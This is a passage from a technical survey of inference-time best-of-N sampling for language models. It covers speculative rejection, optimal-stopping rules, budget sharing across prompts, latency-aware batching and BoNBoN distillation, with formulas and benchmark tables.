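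On 100 AlpacaFarm prompts, with Llama-3-8B as the generator, best-of-N needed 16 to 32 graphics processors to match the reward that speculative rejection reached on one in a similar time. The savings varied with the models, and were smaller for Llama-3-8B-Instruct because it writes shorter responses, which leave fewer chances to reject any. The comparison also somewhat favours speculative rejection, because Sun and colleagues built an efficient system for it but ran best-of-N with a standard library function.

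GPT-4-Turbo then compared the chosen responses with those of best-of-120. The figures are length-corrected win rates, with ArmoRM as the scorer.

| Generator | Best-of-3,840 | Speculative rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 77.2 | 73.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 57.9 | 77.9 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 54.0 | 58.8 |

Speculative rejection should at best match a very large best-of-N, so its 20-point lead with Llama-3-8B is surprising. Differences between the two software systems or over-optimisation in best-of-N might explain part of the lead.

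Sun and colleagues also tried the generator's own mean log-probability as the score, which is close to the likelihood score in RM-BoN. Averaged over the three generators, speculative rejection found slightly more probable responses than best-of-3,840 and ran 40 times faster. But they measured only how probable the responses were, and selecting more strongly for likelihood can favour repetitive text, so a faster search may just find such text sooner.

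### Deciding when to stop sampling

Another way to save is to generate fewer responses when more would add little. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treat this as Pandora's box, an old problem about opening boxes that each cost something and contain an unknown prize. If every sample costs c, on the same scale as the scores, the best rule is to stop at the first response that scores at least τ, where

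$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, r - \tau)\big] = c$$

At this threshold, the average improvement from one more sample equals the penalty c for drawing it. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and c is 0.005, the threshold is 0.9, because a new response has a 10% chance of beating 0.9 and, when it does, beats it by 0.05 on average. The rule then takes 10 samples on average and returns a response with an average score of 0.95. A fixed best-of-N needs 19 samples for the same average, because it keeps sampling after an early high score and stops after N samples even if all of them scored low.

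In practice, the operator doesn't know how the scores for a new prompt are distributed. Kalayci and colleagues estimate the upper part of the distribution from the scores so far and deliberately set the threshold a little high, so that the software doesn't stop too soon. Reward scales also differ between prompts. They therefore estimate the 99th percentile κ of the scores for each prompt and convert a score v into an acceptance rate:

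$$\min\left\{\frac{2e^{v}}{e^{v} + e^{\kappa}},\ 1\right\}$$

A response at the 99th percentile has an acceptance rate of 1, and one that scores a point lower has a rate of 0.54. In tests with four generators, two reward models and 200 prompts, the method matched the acceptance rate of fixed best-of-N with 15% to 35% fewer samples. The savings were largest for the strictest targets.

BEACON makes a similar calculation, assuming that the scores follow a bell curve. It starts with three samples, updates its estimates of the curve's mean and spread after each new one, and stops when the expected improvement no longer justifies generating another sample. It draws more samples when the spread is wide. These are the win rates on AlpacaEval with the 70-billion-parameter reward model and a limit of 32 samples.

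| Generator | One response | Best-of-32 | BEACON | Average samples, BEACON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 16.0 | 25.0 | 23.5 | 14.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.5 | 36.0 | 33.5 | 7.8 |
| Grok-3-Mini | 82.0 | 94.0 | 92.8 | 4.0 |

BEACON used 55% to 88% fewer samples than best-of-32 and lost 1.2 to 2.5 points. But the later samples in best-of-32 add little, and with Qwen a fixed best-of-8 might also have come close to the best-of-32 score. Adaptive stopping therefore contributes less than the reduction in samples implies.

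### Sharing a budget between prompts

An operator with several prompts to answer can also move samples from one prompt to another. *AdaBoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2026) gives an example with two prompts, where 95% of responses to the first succeed and 5% of responses to the second do. With 25 samples each, the expected number of prompts answered successfully is 1.72. If each prompt gets 10 samples first, and the remaining 30 go to whichever prompt still has no success, the expected number rises to 1.87.

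AdaBoN applies this idea to ordinary reward scores. In the main experiment, it had five prompts and an average budget of 120 samples per prompt. It drew 90 samples for each prompt to estimate the distribution of scores, then assigned the remaining 150 one at a time to the prompt with the largest expected gain from another sample. Raman and colleagues added up the best score for each prompt and compared the total with that from an equal split. Across twelve pairings of generator and reward model, AdaBoN's median win rate was between 54% and 62%, where 50% would mean no advantage. Its average win rate rose when more prompts shared the budget.

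That is a modest gain for a method that needs several prompts at once. With a single prompt, AdaBoN just uses the whole budget on it in two stages.

### The price of waiting

Sampling one response at a time saves computation but makes the user wait. Ten responses in succession take about ten times as long as ten written side by side. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, consider this impractical for most online services and allow only two batches. After the first batch, the software estimates the share u of possible responses that would score below the best one so far. With N₂ more samples, this share would rise on average by

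$$\frac{N_2}{N_2+1} - u + \frac{u^{N_2+1}}{N_2+1}$$

The expected gain from ten more samples is 0.038 if u is 0.9 but only 0.002 if u is 0.98. The software requests a second batch if this gain exceeds the combined cost of the samples and the delay. It predicts the delay from the time the first batch took, so a busy server makes a second batch less likely.

Jacobson and colleagues' simulations used real reward scores but invented waiting times. With waiting free of charge, the method matched best-of-40 at 10.1% lower cost. Perfect knowledge of each prompt's scores would have raised this to 25%, and sampling one at a time with that knowledge to almost 49%. Once waiting had a price, the savings depended on how the server behaved:

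- If a large batch took no longer than a small one, the method saved at most 0.5%, because the operator might as well order every sample at once.
- If waiting time grew in proportion to the batch, it saved 14% to 28%, depending on the price of waiting.

All these stopping and sharing rules need scores whose distribution the software can estimate, which can be hard to get from a chat model used as the judge. Raman and colleagues and Jacobson and colleagues assume a smooth distribution, which a judge doesn't produce if it gives many responses the same grade. Summed log-probabilities are smooth, but they can differ by tens of points between candidates. Kalayci and colleagues' method raises e to the power of each score, so a single short response could dominate its estimates.

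### Training the generator on its selected responses

Selection can also take place once, before any user asks a question. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the developer trains the generator on the best of N responses to each of many prompts. The generator then writes only one response per request. In the example with the 7B generator and 70B scorer, the compute per answer falls from 739 trillion operations to about 4 trillion. Building a training set from 10,000 prompts takes about as much compute as answering 10,000 users by best-of-16, so a busy service soon saves that much.

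Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, found that training on the best responses alone improved the generator only slightly. Such training uses one response in every N and discards the information about the scorer in the rest. Their method, BoNBoN, also trains on the worst response.

BoNBoN relies on the fact that best-of-N makes a response of rank u about N u^(N−1) times as likely as before, which raises the best of N samples far above the worst. If π₀ is the original generator and π reproduces best-of-N exactly, the log-ratio log(π/π₀) is higher for the best sample than for the worst by an average of

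$$g_N = (N-1)\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{N-1}\right)$$

For N = 8 this is about 18. The developer therefore knows how far apart training should push the two responses and doesn't have to search for a setting. The training loss is

$$-\alpha \log \pi(y_{\text{best}} \mid x) + (1-\alpha)\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{best}} \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_{\text{best}} \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{worst}} \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_{\text{worst}} \mid x)} - g_N\right)^2$$

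With the second term alone, training could lower the log-probability of the best response by 5 and that of the worst by 23, which gives the right gap of 18 but makes both responses rarer. Other responses would then become more likely, and Gui and colleagues found that these tended to be very long. The first term prevents this by rewarding a high probability for the best response. They set α to 0.005, which gave the two terms about equal influence.

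The BoNBoN experiments used Pythia-2.8B on dialogue and on summaries of Reddit posts. With N = 8, the trained model beat the original about 85% of the time in dialogue, close to the 89% that best-of-8 achieves in theory. Models trained with DPO or the related method IPO could reach similar win rates, but some nearly doubled the average response length. The same reward model ranked the training samples and judged the results, so the experiments show that a generator can learn to imitate selection by a given scorer, but not whether people would like the responses.

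After distillation, the scorer can no longer be changed freely without retraining the generator. The generator has learned the old scorer's preferences, including its mistakes, and a new scorer can choose only among the responses the generator still produces. If the generator imitates best-of-8 perfectly, a response that the old scorer ranked at the median becomes 16 times rarer, so finding it takes about 16 times as many samples, even if the new scorer ranks it highest.

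The developer can instead retrain the original model. Keeping all the candidates from the first round reduces the computation, because the new scorer can rank them without any new generation. But each time the scorer changes, the developer still has to repeat the training run and the scoring passes, which were the larger part of the work in the example.
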